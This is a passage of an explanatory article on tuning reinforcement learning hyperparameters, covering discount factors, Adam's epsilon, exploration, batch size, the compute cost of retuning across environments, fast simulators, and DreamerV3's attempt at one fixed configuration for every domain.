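| 0.9 | 10 | 0.7 seconds | 0.2 seconds | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 6.7 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.00004 |
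| 0.999 | 1,000 | 67 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.37 |

A prize of 1,000 points that is 1,000 decisions away is worth 0.04 points to an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent would choose a single point now instead. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same prize is worth 368 points. The robot would need a discount factor of 0.997 to look 6.7 seconds ahead, as an Atari agent does with 0.99.

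Even within Atari, the time between decisions can vary. Mnih and colleagues had the agent act every fourth frame in all their games except Space Invaders, where it acted every third frame because the blinking lasers were invisible at four. At three frames per decision, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 5 seconds.

A discount factor close to 1 makes learning harder, with no benefit when rewards come quickly. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every decision has a return of 100 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000 with 0.999, so the network must learn values ten times larger. Those values also depend on ten times as many future decisions and the randomness in them.

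Designers adjust the discount factor for such reasons. For the underwater vehicle, *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* lowered it from 0.99 to 0.95 so that the agent would look less far ahead relative to the bonus for completing the route. A bonus 100 decisions away then counts for 0.6% of its value instead of 37%.

The large Atari study by Obando-Ceron and colleagues showed that the best discount factor depends on the game. Because the games differ in many ways besides the delay before rewards, the study didn't show that this delay is the reason. A direct test would change only the delay in a single game.

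### Adam's ε

For a weight whose gradient is steadily $g$, the Adam formula gives a step of

$$\alpha\,\frac{g}{g+\epsilon}$$

so the fraction of the full learning rate that the weight gets depends on how its gradient compares with ε:

| Gradient | Step with ε = 0.00015 | Step with ε = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 40% of full size | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 40% |
| 1 | 100% | 99% |

The arithmetic for ε is the same as for the entropy coefficient, as the two entries of 40% show. Multiplying all the gradients by $c$ has the same effect as dividing ε by $c$. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that gradients still varied almost 10,000-fold between games after clipping, so the same ε could be negligible in one game and slow learning in most of the network in another. They measured the gradient of the whole network, and the gradients of individual weights may vary less or more.

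This may explain why the best ε was far larger at 40 million frames than at 100,000 decisions. The agent makes 100 times as many updates in the longer run, and a large ε slows learning for weights with small gradients, which may be mostly noise. A short run has too few updates for such slow learning. However, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared only the returns for different values of ε, so their results don't establish why the best value changes.

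### Exploration, multi-step updates and batch size

An exploration schedule has a length, and it can suit only a certain data budget. In a run of 200 million frames, the schedule of Mnih and colleagues, from 1 to 0.1 over a million frames, takes up 0.5% of the training. In the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows 400,000 frames, the rate would have fallen only to

$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{400{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.64$$

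by the end. The agent would act at random in 82% of its decisions on average and would never get to practise what it had learned. This follows from arithmetic and needs no experiment. How much exploration a particular game needs is a separate matter, which depends on how hard its rewards are to find by chance.

With a multi-step length of $n$, the learning target is

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n + \gamma^n \max_a Q(s_n,a)$$

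Early in training the estimate $Q$ is mostly wrong, so a short target introduces *bias* by making the agent learn from its own errors. Short targets also carry reward information back slowly. With $n=1$, a reward that comes 20 decisions after a state can affect that state's estimate only after about 20 rounds of updates, but with $n=10$ it takes about two.

Ten-step targets have higher variance than one-step targets. If every reward contains independent noise of the same size, the sum of ten rewards is about 3.2 times as noisy as one reward. The target also includes the results of actions that the agent wouldn't normally choose. If it acts at random 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of the nine actions after the first is random is $1 - 0.9^9$, or 61%. In a game where a single wrong move loses a life, many ten-step targets will therefore make a good position look bad. In a game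 where mistakes matter less, the random actions do little harm.

This would explain why long targets do best in short runs, where the estimates never become very good, and why the best length differs between games. DER's 28-fold gain on Gopher came from changing only the target length, but attributing that gain to bias or variance is an inference.

Batch size affects at least two things, the noise in the gradient and how often the agent reuses each stored step. The noise falls with the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 4 gives a gradient about 2.8 times as noisy as a batch of 32. When the agent makes one update per decision, as in DER and DrQ(ε), it also trains on each stored step about 4 times with a batch of 4, instead of 32 times with a batch of 32. Either difference could explain why the best batch size varied so much between Atari games. To separate them, an experiment would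 have to change the update period along with the batch size, so that the agent trains on each stored step the same number of times.

### Why one-at-a-time tuning fails

The best setting for one hyperparameter depends on the settings of others. Raising the discount factor increases the values the agent must learn, which can require a new learning rate. For weights whose gradients are far below ε, the step is roughly $\alpha g/\epsilon$, so increasing ε tenfold has the same effect as decreasing the learning rate tenfold. Batch size and update period together determine how often the agent reuses its experience.

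An invented example shows what this does to a search. These are the returns for two learning rates and two values of ε:

| | Small ε | Large ε |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 50 | 20 |
| High learning rate | 30 | 90 |

The low learning rate and the small ε give a return of 50. Raising only the learning rate lowers it to 30, and raising only ε lowers it to 20. A search that starts there and changes one hyperparameter at a time therefore keeps the original setting, even on a second pass. Reaching 90 requires raising both together. The repair of MBPO was similar, since one of its two changes was nearly useless alone but valuable in combination with the other.

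Adkins and colleagues tried five values for each of four PPO hyperparameters and tested every combination, which few studies have the compute to do. The hyperparameters were the learning rates of the policy and the value estimate, the entropy coefficient, and λ, which sets the weights on multi-step estimates of different lengths. They ran all 625 settings on all five robots. One setting ranked near the top on HalfCheetah but did poorly on Swimmer.

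They then asked how many of the four hyperparameters a user has to tune separately for each robot, while keeping the others at their values from the best fixed setting. For some versions of PPO, the score levelled off once three were tuned, but for others it rose almost in a straight line up to all four, so tuning only the learning rate would miss much of the gain. They considered only these four of PPO's 24 hyperparameters.

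### Small changes to one environment

Evidence from Agar.io's mini-games suggests that the best setting can change even when only a detail of the environment does, since PPO often collapsed with a setting chosen for a closely related version of the game. Eimer, Benjamins and Lindauer (2022), in *Hyperparameters in Contextual RL are Highly Situational*, studied an even smaller change. They trained one group of agents to observe a physical quantity that varied from one episode to the next, and another group without that observation. The quantity was gravity for a pendulum and for Lunar Lander, and the length of the first link for the jointed arm Acrobot. The physics and the task were the same for both groups.

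An automated tuner called PB2 trained eight agents at once for each case and adjusted their hyperparameters as they learned. Eimer and colleagues then reran the resulting schedules with five new seeds:

| Environment | Algorithm | Quantity hidden | Quantity visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | DDPG | −312 | −262 |
| Acrobot | PPO | −185 | −80 |
| Lunar Lander | PPO | improved, but did not solve the task | no improvement |

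The scores for the first two are the best reached, and higher is better. Agents that could see the quantity did better there but were harder to tune. On Acrobot, most seeds failed when the quantity was visible, and the schedules that PB2 found changed more during training. On Lunar Lander, seeing the quantity seemed to make learning impossible. Eimer and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that the network was too small or that each level of gravity needs its own hyperparameters.

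The study doesn't show that the best values differ between strong and weak gravity, because it compares two ways of observing the same physics. PB2 also ran with only one seed per case, and searches with different seeds might have found different schedules even under identical conditions. Eimer and colleagues call their conclusions preliminary for this reason. *Contextualize Me* (2022) reports significant differences in tuning between hidden and visible quantities in the same three environments with DQN and DDPG, so the original result is less likely to be due to chance. The mini-games provide stronger evidence on whether settings transfer between variants.

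### Data and targets that move

In supervised learning, such as training a network to label photographs, the examples and their correct labels are fixed. A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data, so the data change as its policy improves. Its learning targets also change, because they depend on its own estimates. An agent that has just learned to reach the second level of a game sees new screens and new rewards, and a learning rate that suited the first level may not suit them. Obando-Ceron and colleagues suspect that this explains many of their reversals, but they didn't test it.

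If they are right, the best setting should shift even within one run. Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023), in *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*, looked for such shifts with DQN on Cartpole, SAC on Hopper and PPO on a two-legged walker. They divided training into three or four phases and tried 128 combinations of learning rate, discount factor and one other hyperparameter in each, with five seeds per combination. At the end of a phase, they picked the agent that led to the best final result, and all 128 combinations in the next phase continued from that agent. This shared starting point lets the comparison show which combination is best from then on, regardless of earlier learning.

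The region of good settings moved between phases, most clearly for PPO. For DQN, it was narrow by the last phase, with the best discount factor around 0.984. SAC was less sensitive to its settings. Its best discount factors stayed between about 0.984 and 0.998 in every phase, and the range of good learning rates grew wider. Each algorithm ran in only one environment, so the difference between SAC and PPO could come from the algorithms or from their environments (Hopper for SAC, the walker for PPO). The study also measured returns at the end of each phase, which favours settings that raise returns quickly. Mohan and colleagues argue that the results support changing hyperparameters during training, but a shift in the best settings doesn't prove that a schedule would beat the best fixed setting.

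*Beyond Success Rates* (Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) applied the same approach to agents that learn to reach goals from a fixed recording of earlier behaviour, without gathering any experience of their own. Each of four methods estimates the advantage $A$ of every recorded action, and the policy then imitates the actions with weights of $e^{\kappa A}$, up to a limit. Below that limit, the weights depend only on the product $\kappa A$, so a task with advantages ten times larger needs a $\kappa$ ten times smaller to give the same weights, just as the entropy coefficient has to be adjusted to the scale of the rewards.

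Töpperwien and colleagues tried 64 combinations of $\kappa$ and the learning rate. This is the share of them that came within 10% of each method's best success rate, with that best rate in brackets:

| Method | Robot in a maze (AntMaze-M) | Moving a cube | Scene with several objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | 66% (0.83) | 8% (0.28) | 3% (0.19) |
| QRL | 59% (0.84) | 2% (0.18) | 8% (0.22) |
| GCIQL | 3% (0.70) | 28% (0.77) | 47% (0.87) |
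| GCIVL | 3% (0.74) | 56% (0.91) | 41% (0.73) |

In the maze, GCIQL's small region of good settings also moved during training, more than those of the other methods. This may be because the targets that GCIQL computes from its own estimates change during training, but the experiment didn't isolate their effect. Changes in the data can't be the cause, because the recorded dataset is fixed.

The table also shows that the amount of tuning a method needs depends on the task. More than half of GCIVL's 64 settings come close to its best result on the cube, but only two come close to its best result in the maze. Someone who had tried the method only on the cube would think it hardly needs tuning.

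## What retuning costs as environments multiply

Tuning an algorithm separately in every environment costs

$$\text{environments} \times \text{trials} \times \text{seeds} \times \text{cost of one run}$$

where each trial tests one setting. The cost grows in proportion to the number of environments because agents usually start from scratch in each one. As Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, point out, people who work with text or images can adapt a large pretrained network instead.

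### Filling in the sum

Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran their Atari experiments on Tesla P100 graphics processors (GPUs). A run of 100,000 decisions took two to four hours, and a run of 40 million frames took one to two days. At a day and a half per run, a search on one game with thirty trials of five seeds each would take 225 GPU-days. Repeating it on all 26 games would take 16 GPU-years.

Most researchers save compute by tuning on only a few games. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021), a study of exploration on Atari, reports that tuning took 8,640 GPU-hours for about ten settings on six games, and that the final experiments on all 57 games took 49,248. At the same rate per game, tuning on all 57 would have taken about 82,000 GPU-hours, more than the final experiments. The totals are rough upper estimates, but the ratio between them should be more reliable.

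Two other large studies show how much the cost of one run can vary. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, used nearly a million GPU-hours to train 162,864 policies on fixed recordings of earlier behaviour, or about six hours per policy. Adkins and colleagues needed only 4.5 GPU-years for their 4.3 million PPO runs on simulated robots, about 33 seconds each. Here is what 30 trials with five seeds would cost in one environment at these rates:

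| Study | One run | Time per run | 150 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obando-Ceron and colleagues, small budget | 100,000 decisions | 2–4 hours | 19 GPU-days |
| Obando-Ceron and colleagues, large budget | 10 million decisions | 1–2 days | 225 GPU-days |
| Omi and colleagues | training on a recorded dataset | about 6 hours | 38 GPU-days |
| Adkins and colleagues | 3 million decisions | about 33 seconds | 83 minutes |

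Researchers can partly choose how many trials to run. Omi and colleagues ran about 200 for most pairs of algorithm and dataset, but on robot control and navigation tasks most of the gain in score came within the first 25 to 50, which they recommend as a practical budget. At six hours per run, that is roughly 150 to 300 GPU-hours per pair. On Atari, scores kept rising throughout the search.

They also found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of cases, although the two were comparable among the best quarter of settings. This suggests running one seed per setting at first and adding seeds only for the best settings. Thirty single runs followed by five seeds for each of the five best settings make 55 runs, which would cut the 225 GPU-days to about 83. Relying on one seed is riskier for agents that gather their own data. For example, DQN's default setting on Cartpole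 failed completely in about 70% of runs, so a single seed could easily eliminate a setting that sometimes works.

### Where the time goes

The time for one run is roughly

$$N \times (t_{\text{env}} + u \times t_{\text{update}})$$

where $N$ is the number of decisions, $t_{\text{env}}$ the time the environment takes per decision, $u$ the number of network updates per decision, and $t_{\text{update}}$ the time per update. Short runs can take longer than this predicts because of fixed costs such as evaluation.

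Adkins and colleagues' runs processed about 90,000 decisions a second, compared with about 60 to 120 in the longer Atari runs, partly because the whole training loop, including the simulated physics, ran on the GPU. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) report in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* that simulation takes 50% to 90% of training time in typical reinforcement learning. The speed of the environment therefore largely determines how long tuning takes for algorithms like PPO, which update the network rarely relative to the data they collect.

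Simulator speed doesn't explain the whole gap between the two studies. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) reports that the Atari game Breakout runs at about 1,200 steps a second on one processor core. At that speed, ten million decisions take a little over two hours, a small part of a run that lasted a day or two. The Atari agents updated their networks at every decision, and those updates probably took most of the remaining time.

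### What fast simulators change

Usually the simulator runs on ordinary processors and the network on a GPU, so training repeatedly stops to move data between them. Brax, a physics simulator from Google, runs thousands of copies of a simulated robot on the same chip that trains the network. Freeman and Frey (2021), in *Speeding Up Reinforcement Learning with a New Physics Simulation Engine*, explain that all the copies must perform the same calculations for this to work. Brax therefore replaces many of the simulator's either-or steps, such as checking whether a foot is touching the ground, with smooth approximations.

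In *Brax*, Freeman, Frey and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train the four-legged Ant to run well. Training took about ten seconds, compared with close to half an hour for a standard implementation. An article by Freeman and Frey puts the older time at about three hours. Even at half an hour each, 150 runs done one after another would take about three days, compared with 25 minutes in Brax.

PufferLib instead uses environments written in C. Suarez reports that each of the first 12 ran at more than a million steps a second on one processor core. He says that with standard tools, modern GPUs are often only 5% to 20% busy because they are waiting for the environment. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* describes training at up to four million steps a second on one GPU. PufferLib's developers used to run about 200 experiments to tune for each new environment. Their version of Breakout now takes 20 to 30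 seconds to solve, and 200 runs of that length take about an hour and a half.

These speeds apply to small networks and environments written to be fast. With the original Atari games, PufferLib trains at up to 30,000 steps a second, which is 30 times faster than the original version of CleanRL but far below four million.

Writing a fast version of an environment used to take months of specialised work. Karten and colleagues had coding agents, AI programs that write software, do this work. PPO training on a Pokémon battle simulator went from 681 steps a second to about 15 million, but the gain on a Game Boy emulator was only 1.5-fold.

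The rewritten copy also has to behave like the original. In one robot simulator, the agent got the sign of a force wrong and failed to produce a correct version in 42 rounds while it could only compare whole episodes. Once it tested components separately, it needed five rounds. An inexact copy is a new environment, so the best setting there may not be the best in the original. The two versions of Hopper show that a small difference can be enough to change which setting is best.

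### Algorithms and machines that stay slow

Freeman and colleagues measured how training time is divided in Brax. PPO on Ant spent 75% of its time in the environment, even though that environment is very fast, while SAC spent only 12% there and 78% on network updates. If the environment takes a share $p$ of the time, even an infinitely fast simulator can make training at most $1/(1-p)$ times faster. The maximum speedup is therefore fourfold for PPO and about 14% for SAC.

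Larger networks also reduce the share of PPO's training time spent running the environment. When the network had 200 million weights, Karten and colleagues' fast single-agent environments took up at most 4% of training time, so speeding them up further would hardly shorten tuning.

Algorithms whose updates take a lot of computation can instead make fewer of them. Clark and colleagues' agent, which extends Rainbow, plays 64 copies of a game at once and makes one update per 64 decisions with a batch of 256, whereas Rainbow makes one per four decisions with a batch of 32. On a high-end desktop computer, the agent trains on 200 million Atari frames in under 12 hours, while Rainbow takes 35. Clark and colleagues chose the low update rate to save time, although earlier work had found that more updates can improve performance.

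The update period therefore affects both an agent's score and the compute each trial needs. In the Atari study, an update period of 6 needed only a sixth as many updates as a period of 1 and did much better in long runs, but the period of 1 did better in short runs. Counting a search's trials but not its GPU-hours would miss the difference in compute.

Physical machines can't run faster than real time. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second needs about 17 hours to make the three million decisions that Adkins and colleagues' PPO runs made in 33 seconds. A search with 150 runs would keep it running continuously for more than three months, not counting repairs and resets. More robots would shorten the wait but not reduce the total machine time. Karten and colleagues also note that systems with real hardware in the loop may need extra engineering before their method can help.

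### The work besides computing

A new environment also takes people's time, which the cost sum leaves out. Many learning libraries expect observations and actions in the form Atari provides, an image and a single choice of action. Suarez gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game drawn in text characters with a separate panel of information. Its learning environment supplies several arrays of different shapes, so users have to write a *wrapper*, code that packs them into one array and lets the network unpack them. Such code is easy to get wrong and hard to test. PufferLib supplies ready-made wrappers and tiny test environments that expose common bugs. In one of these environments, the agent only has to repeat a short sequence from memory.

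Without such checks, a bug can look like a bad setting, because both produce an agent that doesn't learn. Someone who starts tuning too early may use the whole tuning budget searching for values that can't fix the problem, much as happened in the 441 failed runs of MBPO.

Loon's project to steer stratospheric balloons, published in *Nature* in 2020, shows how much work can come before and alongside tuning. Loon, which used balloons to provide internet access, wanted to replace its navigation software. According to *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the team built a new distributed training system around the company's own balloon simulator, and the agent learned from tens of millions of simulated flight hours. That is thousands of years of flying, so training on real balloons was not feasible.

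*how to drive a balloon* describes how the researchers altered historical weather data to create many wind scenarios, modelled a balloon's flight through them, and designed a reward that was highest when the balloon stayed within 50 kilometres of its base station. The learning algorithm was a descendant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns, not just their average. Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020) reported that the resulting controller flew a balloon over the Pacific for 39 days. Testing 30 settings for 39 days each on one balloon would have taken more than three years.

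Bellemare and Machado, two of the eight people who wrote *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, had both worked on the Atari benchmark, but their team still could not simply reuse a published setting. Obando-Ceron and colleagues write that both this project and the 2022 project to control a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, took large teams many months and a lot of computing. The teams changed the networks, designed rewards and tuned many hyperparameters. The account of the balloon project is first-hand, since Castro helped write both papers, but it doesn't separate the time spent on tuning from the rest.

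Clark and colleagues had an easier time moving their Atari agent to three Nintendo Wii games, in work presented at a 2025 conference. They enlarged the input image from 84 by 84 pixels to 140 by 114, and ran four copies of each game instead of 64 because the games needed more memory and processing power. The agent beat the final level of *Super Mario Galaxy*, consistently came first on a hard *Mario Kart* track and defeated every opponent in a *Mortal Kombat* mode. Rainbow stopped improving before it completed any of these tasks. The result is encouraging for people whose problem resembles a video game, with a screen to look at and buttons to press, but a balloon or a reactor has neither.

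### Who can't afford it

In 2020, *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro) calculated that the published experiments supporting Rainbow took about 34,200 GPU-hours, or almost four years on one GPU, not counting tuning. A P100 GPU then cost about $6,000, or around 20 months of the average minimum wage in South America. Tuning with thirty trials per game at the same rate would have taken about a million GPU-hours, as much as the whole JumpStart study.

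Fast simulators have made retuning quicker for some groups. PufferAI says that academic labs with a handful of GPUs "now effectively have thousands". This is a developer promoting its own product, but the claim is roughly true for small networks in environments written for speed. At Adkins and colleagues' rate, a lab with one GPU could run 150 PPO runs in each of ten environments in about 14 hours. If each run took as long as the longer Atari runs, the same search would take more than six years.

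Retuning is still out of reach for groups that have a slow simulator, a large network or a physical system, and no money for many machines. Obando-Ceron and colleagues similarly note that groups without large computing budgets struggle to apply published methods to practical problems. Access to the simulator can be another barrier. Loon's simulator was proprietary, and outsiders had no public counterpart until *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) presented one about 14 months after the *Nature* paper.

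## One fixed configuration for every domain

One way to avoid retuning is to build an algorithm that performs well in every domain with the same settings. DreamerV3 has the strongest claim to have achieved this. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues reported that it beat specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks with one configuration. *Nature* published a revised version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, in 2025.

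The usual settings for different domains differ widely. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) compares Rainbow's Atari settings with those of TD3, a common algorithm for simulated robots. Both use a discount factor of 0.99 and a buffer of a million steps. But TD3's learning rate is 16 times higher, its Adam ε is 15,000 times smaller, and it starts with 1,000 random steps, compared with Rainbow's 20,000.

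DreamerV3's own predecessor, DreamerV2, came with instructions for retuning. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) recommends a search over three hyperparameters for each new task, which makes 32 combinations:

| Hyperparameter | Values to search for DreamerV2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the KL loss in the world model | 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 | fixed, with a cut-off |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.00003, 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 | 0.0003, after rescaling returns |
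| Discount factor | 0.99, 0.999 | 0.997 |

DreamerV3 has mechanisms meant to let one KL weight and one entropy coefficient work in every environment. It has no such mechanism for the discount factor, and its value of 0.997 is a compromise between earlier candidates. At that value, the agent looks about 333 decisions ahead, which is 22 seconds in Atari or 17 seconds in Minecraft.

### How DreamerV3 learns

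DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains its policy on the predictions. SimPLe did this by predicting whole Atari screens. DreamerV3 predicts compressed codes instead:

1. An encoder turns each observation into a short code.
2. A sequence model keeps a memory of past codes and actions.
3. A predictor guesses the next code from that memory alone, before the next observation arrives.
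4. Other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and reconstruct the observation from the code and the memory.

The policy (the *actor*) and the value network (the *critic*) then learn entirely from imagined 15-step sequences that start from states in the replay buffer. In the real environment, the actor picks actions without planning ahead.

The KL loss in the table measures the mismatch between the encoder's code and the predictor's output. In earlier world models, the right weight for this loss depended on how the environment looked. Most of a detailed 3D scene is irrelevant, so a high weight helps by making the codes simpler. In a game with a plain background, a few pixels may be the ball, and a high weight can erase them from the codes. DreamerV3 ignores the mismatch once it falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) and gives the loss a tenth as much weight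 when training the encoder as when training the predictor. When Hafner and colleagues removed their techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, removing this combination lowered performance the most.

### Removing the scale of the numbers

The other techniques mostly deal with differences in scale. A fixed learning rate or entropy coefficient has a different effect when rewards are larger, so DreamerV3 converts rewards, returns and observations to a similar range before using them in training.

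The simplest tool is the *symlog* function, which compresses large numbers and keeps their sign:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

| $x$ | symlog$(x)$ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 4.62 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 |

A network trained on these targets outputs the compressed number, and the inverse function, symexp, converts it back. In the earlier example, Adam could raise an output by about 0.05 per update, and the output needed 2,000 updates to reach a return of 100 and 195,000 to reach 10,000. With symlog, it needs about 90 and 180 updates.

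Symlog can make predictions far too low when the target is random. Suppose a state leads to a return of 10,000 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average return is 5,000, but a network trained with squared error on the symlog targets learns the average of 9.21 and 0, about 4.6, which symexp converts to 99. DreamerV3 therefore uses plain symlog for observations and a different method for rewards and returns, which are often noisy.

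That method is *two-hot* prediction. The network outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of values, called bins, and its prediction is the average of the bins weighted by those probabilities. The bins run from about -485 million to 485 million, close together near zero and increasingly far apart further out. A target between two bins is split between them. If neighbouring bins are at 100 and 117, a target of 110 puts 41% on the lower bin and 59% on the upper one. In the coin-flip example, the network can put half its probability near 0 and half near 10,000, which averages to the correct 5,000.

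Two-hot prediction also keeps the scale of the returns from affecting the size of the updates. The network learns to match target probabilities, so the error signal at each output lies between −1 and 1 whether the return is 10 or 10 million.

The third technique concerns exploration. DreamerV3's actor, like SAC's, earns a bonus for randomness. To hold the bonus in proportion to the rewards, DreamerV3 keeps a running estimate $S$ of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, and divides by it:

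$$\frac{R - v}{\max(1,\,S)}$$

Here $R$ is the return and $v$ is the critic's estimate of it. If returns mostly lie between 0 and 500, the agent divides by 500. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the agent divides by 5,000, so the balance between reward and randomness stays the same. Percentiles are safer than the minimum and maximum because a single lucky episode can't stretch the range.

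The lower bound of 1 is for environments where rewards are rare. An agent that has found almost nothing may have returns that differ by only 0.02, all of it noise. Dividing by 0.02 would make the noise 50 times larger, and it would outweigh the bonus for exploring just when the agent most needs to explore. With the bound, the returns stay small and the bonus dominates.

Because of the bound, the method still depends partly on reward scale. When the range is below 1, making all rewards ten times smaller makes the bonus ten times larger relative to the rewards, as in ordinary SAC. Someone whose rewards are tiny only because of their units should rescale them first.

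DreamerV3 also changes the optimiser, which is relevant to the odd behaviour of Adam's ε in the large Atari study. It uses a variant called LaProp with an ε of $10^{-20}$, far smaller than almost any gradient. It also limits each gradient to 30% of the size of the weights it changes, so the limit doesn't have to be reset when the loss changes scale.

### What the tests covered

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on eight benchmarks. Their preprint lists 191 tasks, counting 26 Atari games twice because they appear at two data budgets. The other benchmarks cover 3D mazes (DMLab), games with randomly generated levels (ProcGen), simulated robots observed through joint readings or camera images, small diagnostic problems (BSuite), and Minecraft. The researchers ran five seeds per task on most of the benchmarks.

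"Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models" compared DreamerV3 mostly with published scores of algorithms that specialists had designed and tuned for each benchmark. The paper also ran PPO with one configuration on every benchmark, after tuning its learning rate, entropy coefficient and batch size to do well across the domains. This PPO was a fair baseline, since it matched the published score of a highly tuned PPO on ProcGen. DreamerV3 beat it on every benchmark.

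In the *Nature* version, Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 matches or exceeds the best specialized algorithms. It matches them on the benchmark of robots observed through joint readings, where the preprint had claimed a new record. For *Nature*, Hafner and colleagues doubled the amount of training data allowed on that benchmark and added TD-MPC2, a strong rival, to the comparison. EfficientZero still scores higher on the Atari 100k benchmark, but the team set it aside because it ends levels early to get more varied data.

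A benchmark average can hide a bad failure, such as DreamerV3's on the Atari game Skiing. It scored −29,965, much worse than random play at −17,098. PPO and MuZero, a planning algorithm from DeepMind, did just as badly. Reward clipping can make Skiing unsolvable, but DreamerV3 doesn't clip rewards, so its failure must have another cause. On Road Runner, DreamerV3 scored 150,402, while PPO with its single setting scored 423,995.

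Most of these benchmarks can't show how well the configuration would work in a new domain. For example, Hafner and colleagues tried other ways of balancing reward and randomness but "did not find stable hyperparameters across domains", which means that results from several domains guided the design. The scores are therefore like those of the CHS, which tunes and tests on the same environments.

Minecraft is a better test of a fixed configuration. A run takes about nine days on a GPU, too long for much tuning, so Hafner and colleagues used the defaults for their agent, though they tuned the other algorithms somewhat. The agent sees the game in first person and earns a reward of 1 for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, which experienced players take about 20 minutes to get.

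| Algorithm | Average return in Minecraft |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 |
| IMPALA | 7.1 |
| Rainbow | 6.3 |
| PPO | 5.1 |

All ten DreamerV3 runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and none of the other algorithms' runs did. By the end, DreamerV3 found diamonds in only about 0.4% of episodes. Hafner and colleagues left the algorithm unchanged but, following earlier work, made blocks break faster. Breaking a block normally requires holding a button for hundreds of steps, which a randomly acting agent would almost never do. All four algorithms played this easier version. Even so, the result is the best evidence that DreamerV3's defaults work in a domain where nobody tuned them.

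### What still differed between domains

"Fixed hyperparameters" refers to a table of about two dozen values, including the learning rate, the batch size and the loss weights. A second table in the preprint shows what did change:

| Benchmark | Environment steps | Replay ratio | Decisions per network update | Network weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | 100 million | 32 | 32 | 200 million |
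| DMLab | 100 million | 32 | 32 | 200 million |
| Atari | 200 million | 32 | 32 | 200 million |
| ProcGen | 50 million | 64 | 16 | 200 million |
| Atari 100k | 400,000 | 128 | 8 | 200 million |
| Robots, camera images | 1 million | 512 | 2 | 12 million |
| Robots, joint readings | 500,000 | 512 | 2 | 12 million |
| BSuite | varies | 1,024 | 1 | 200 million |

The *replay ratio* is the number of stored steps the agent trains on for every step it collects. Each update uses 1,024 stored steps, so a ratio of 32 means one update for every 32 steps collected. Hafner and colleagues chose the ratio to fit each benchmark's data budget, and the highest ratio is 32 times the lowest.

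This setting is the update period under another name, and Obando-Ceron and colleagues found the update period to be one of the two hyperparameters least consistent between data budgets. DreamerV3 updates its network four times as often on Atari 100k as on full Atari. Van Hasselt and colleagues also raised Rainbow's update rate by a factor of four to make DER. DreamerV3's designers therefore still set this hyperparameter by hand.

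Hafner and colleagues argue that the replay ratio is a choice about how much computing to use, not a setting to search for. In tests on one DMLab maze and on Crafter, a small survival game, a higher ratio always gave better results, and so did a larger network, so a user could set both as high as the hardware allows. By contrast, updating too often in long runs hurt DQN's descendants. If the pattern holds in general, it is a real advantage, but two environments are thin evidence. The smaller network on the robot tasks matters less, because they report that it did as well there as the large one.

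Other users of DreamerV3 also change these two values. *DreamSmooth* (2023), which tests a way of spreading rare rewards over neighbouring steps, ran it with a replay ratio of 64 on several robot manipulation tasks, 512 on the DeepMind Control Suite and 1,024 on Atari. The network size ranged from the small version to the extra-large one. The other hyperparameters came from Hafner and colleagues' paper.

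### The same techniques in PPO

Most of DreamerV3's techniques don't depend on world models, so they might make any algorithm easier to reuse. Sullivan and colleagues tested this by adding them to PPO. Along with symlog, two-hot prediction and percentile scaling, they included a penalty that keeps the critic close to a running average of itself, and a rule that the agent picks 1% of its actions at random. They used three seeds for the 57 Atari games and five for 35 DeepMind Control Suite tasks.

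The researchers tuned the techniques by hand and used Optuna to search for a better learning rate, entropy coefficient and value-loss weight for the version that combined all the techniques. Nothing they tried beat the CleanRL library's default PPO settings, so they kept those defaults throughout.

| Change to PPO | Atari, clipped rewards | Atari, original rewards | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
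| All techniques | about the same | much better | worse |
| Symlog on value targets only | worse | much better | worse |
| Two-hot only | worse | similar or better | worse |
| Percentile scaling only | similar or slightly worse | slightly better | similar or slightly worse |

The techniques helped where rewards differed widely in size. Rewards in the Control Suite lie between 0 and 1 by design, and clipping keeps Atari rewards in a similarly narrow range. Reward scale was therefore only a small problem in both, and the techniques did some harm.

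A technique that removes one hyperparameter can easily introduce another, and two of these techniques needed tuning of their own. In the Control Suite, returns could fall to zero when the percentile estimate changed too quickly, so Sullivan and colleagues raised its decay rate from DreamerV3's 0.99 to 0.995 there and to 0.999 on Atari. Two-hot prediction needs a range for its bins. With symlog, one range fits everything, but without it they used ±15,000 for the original Atari rewards and ±1,000 elsewhere, and the choice had a large effect on scores.

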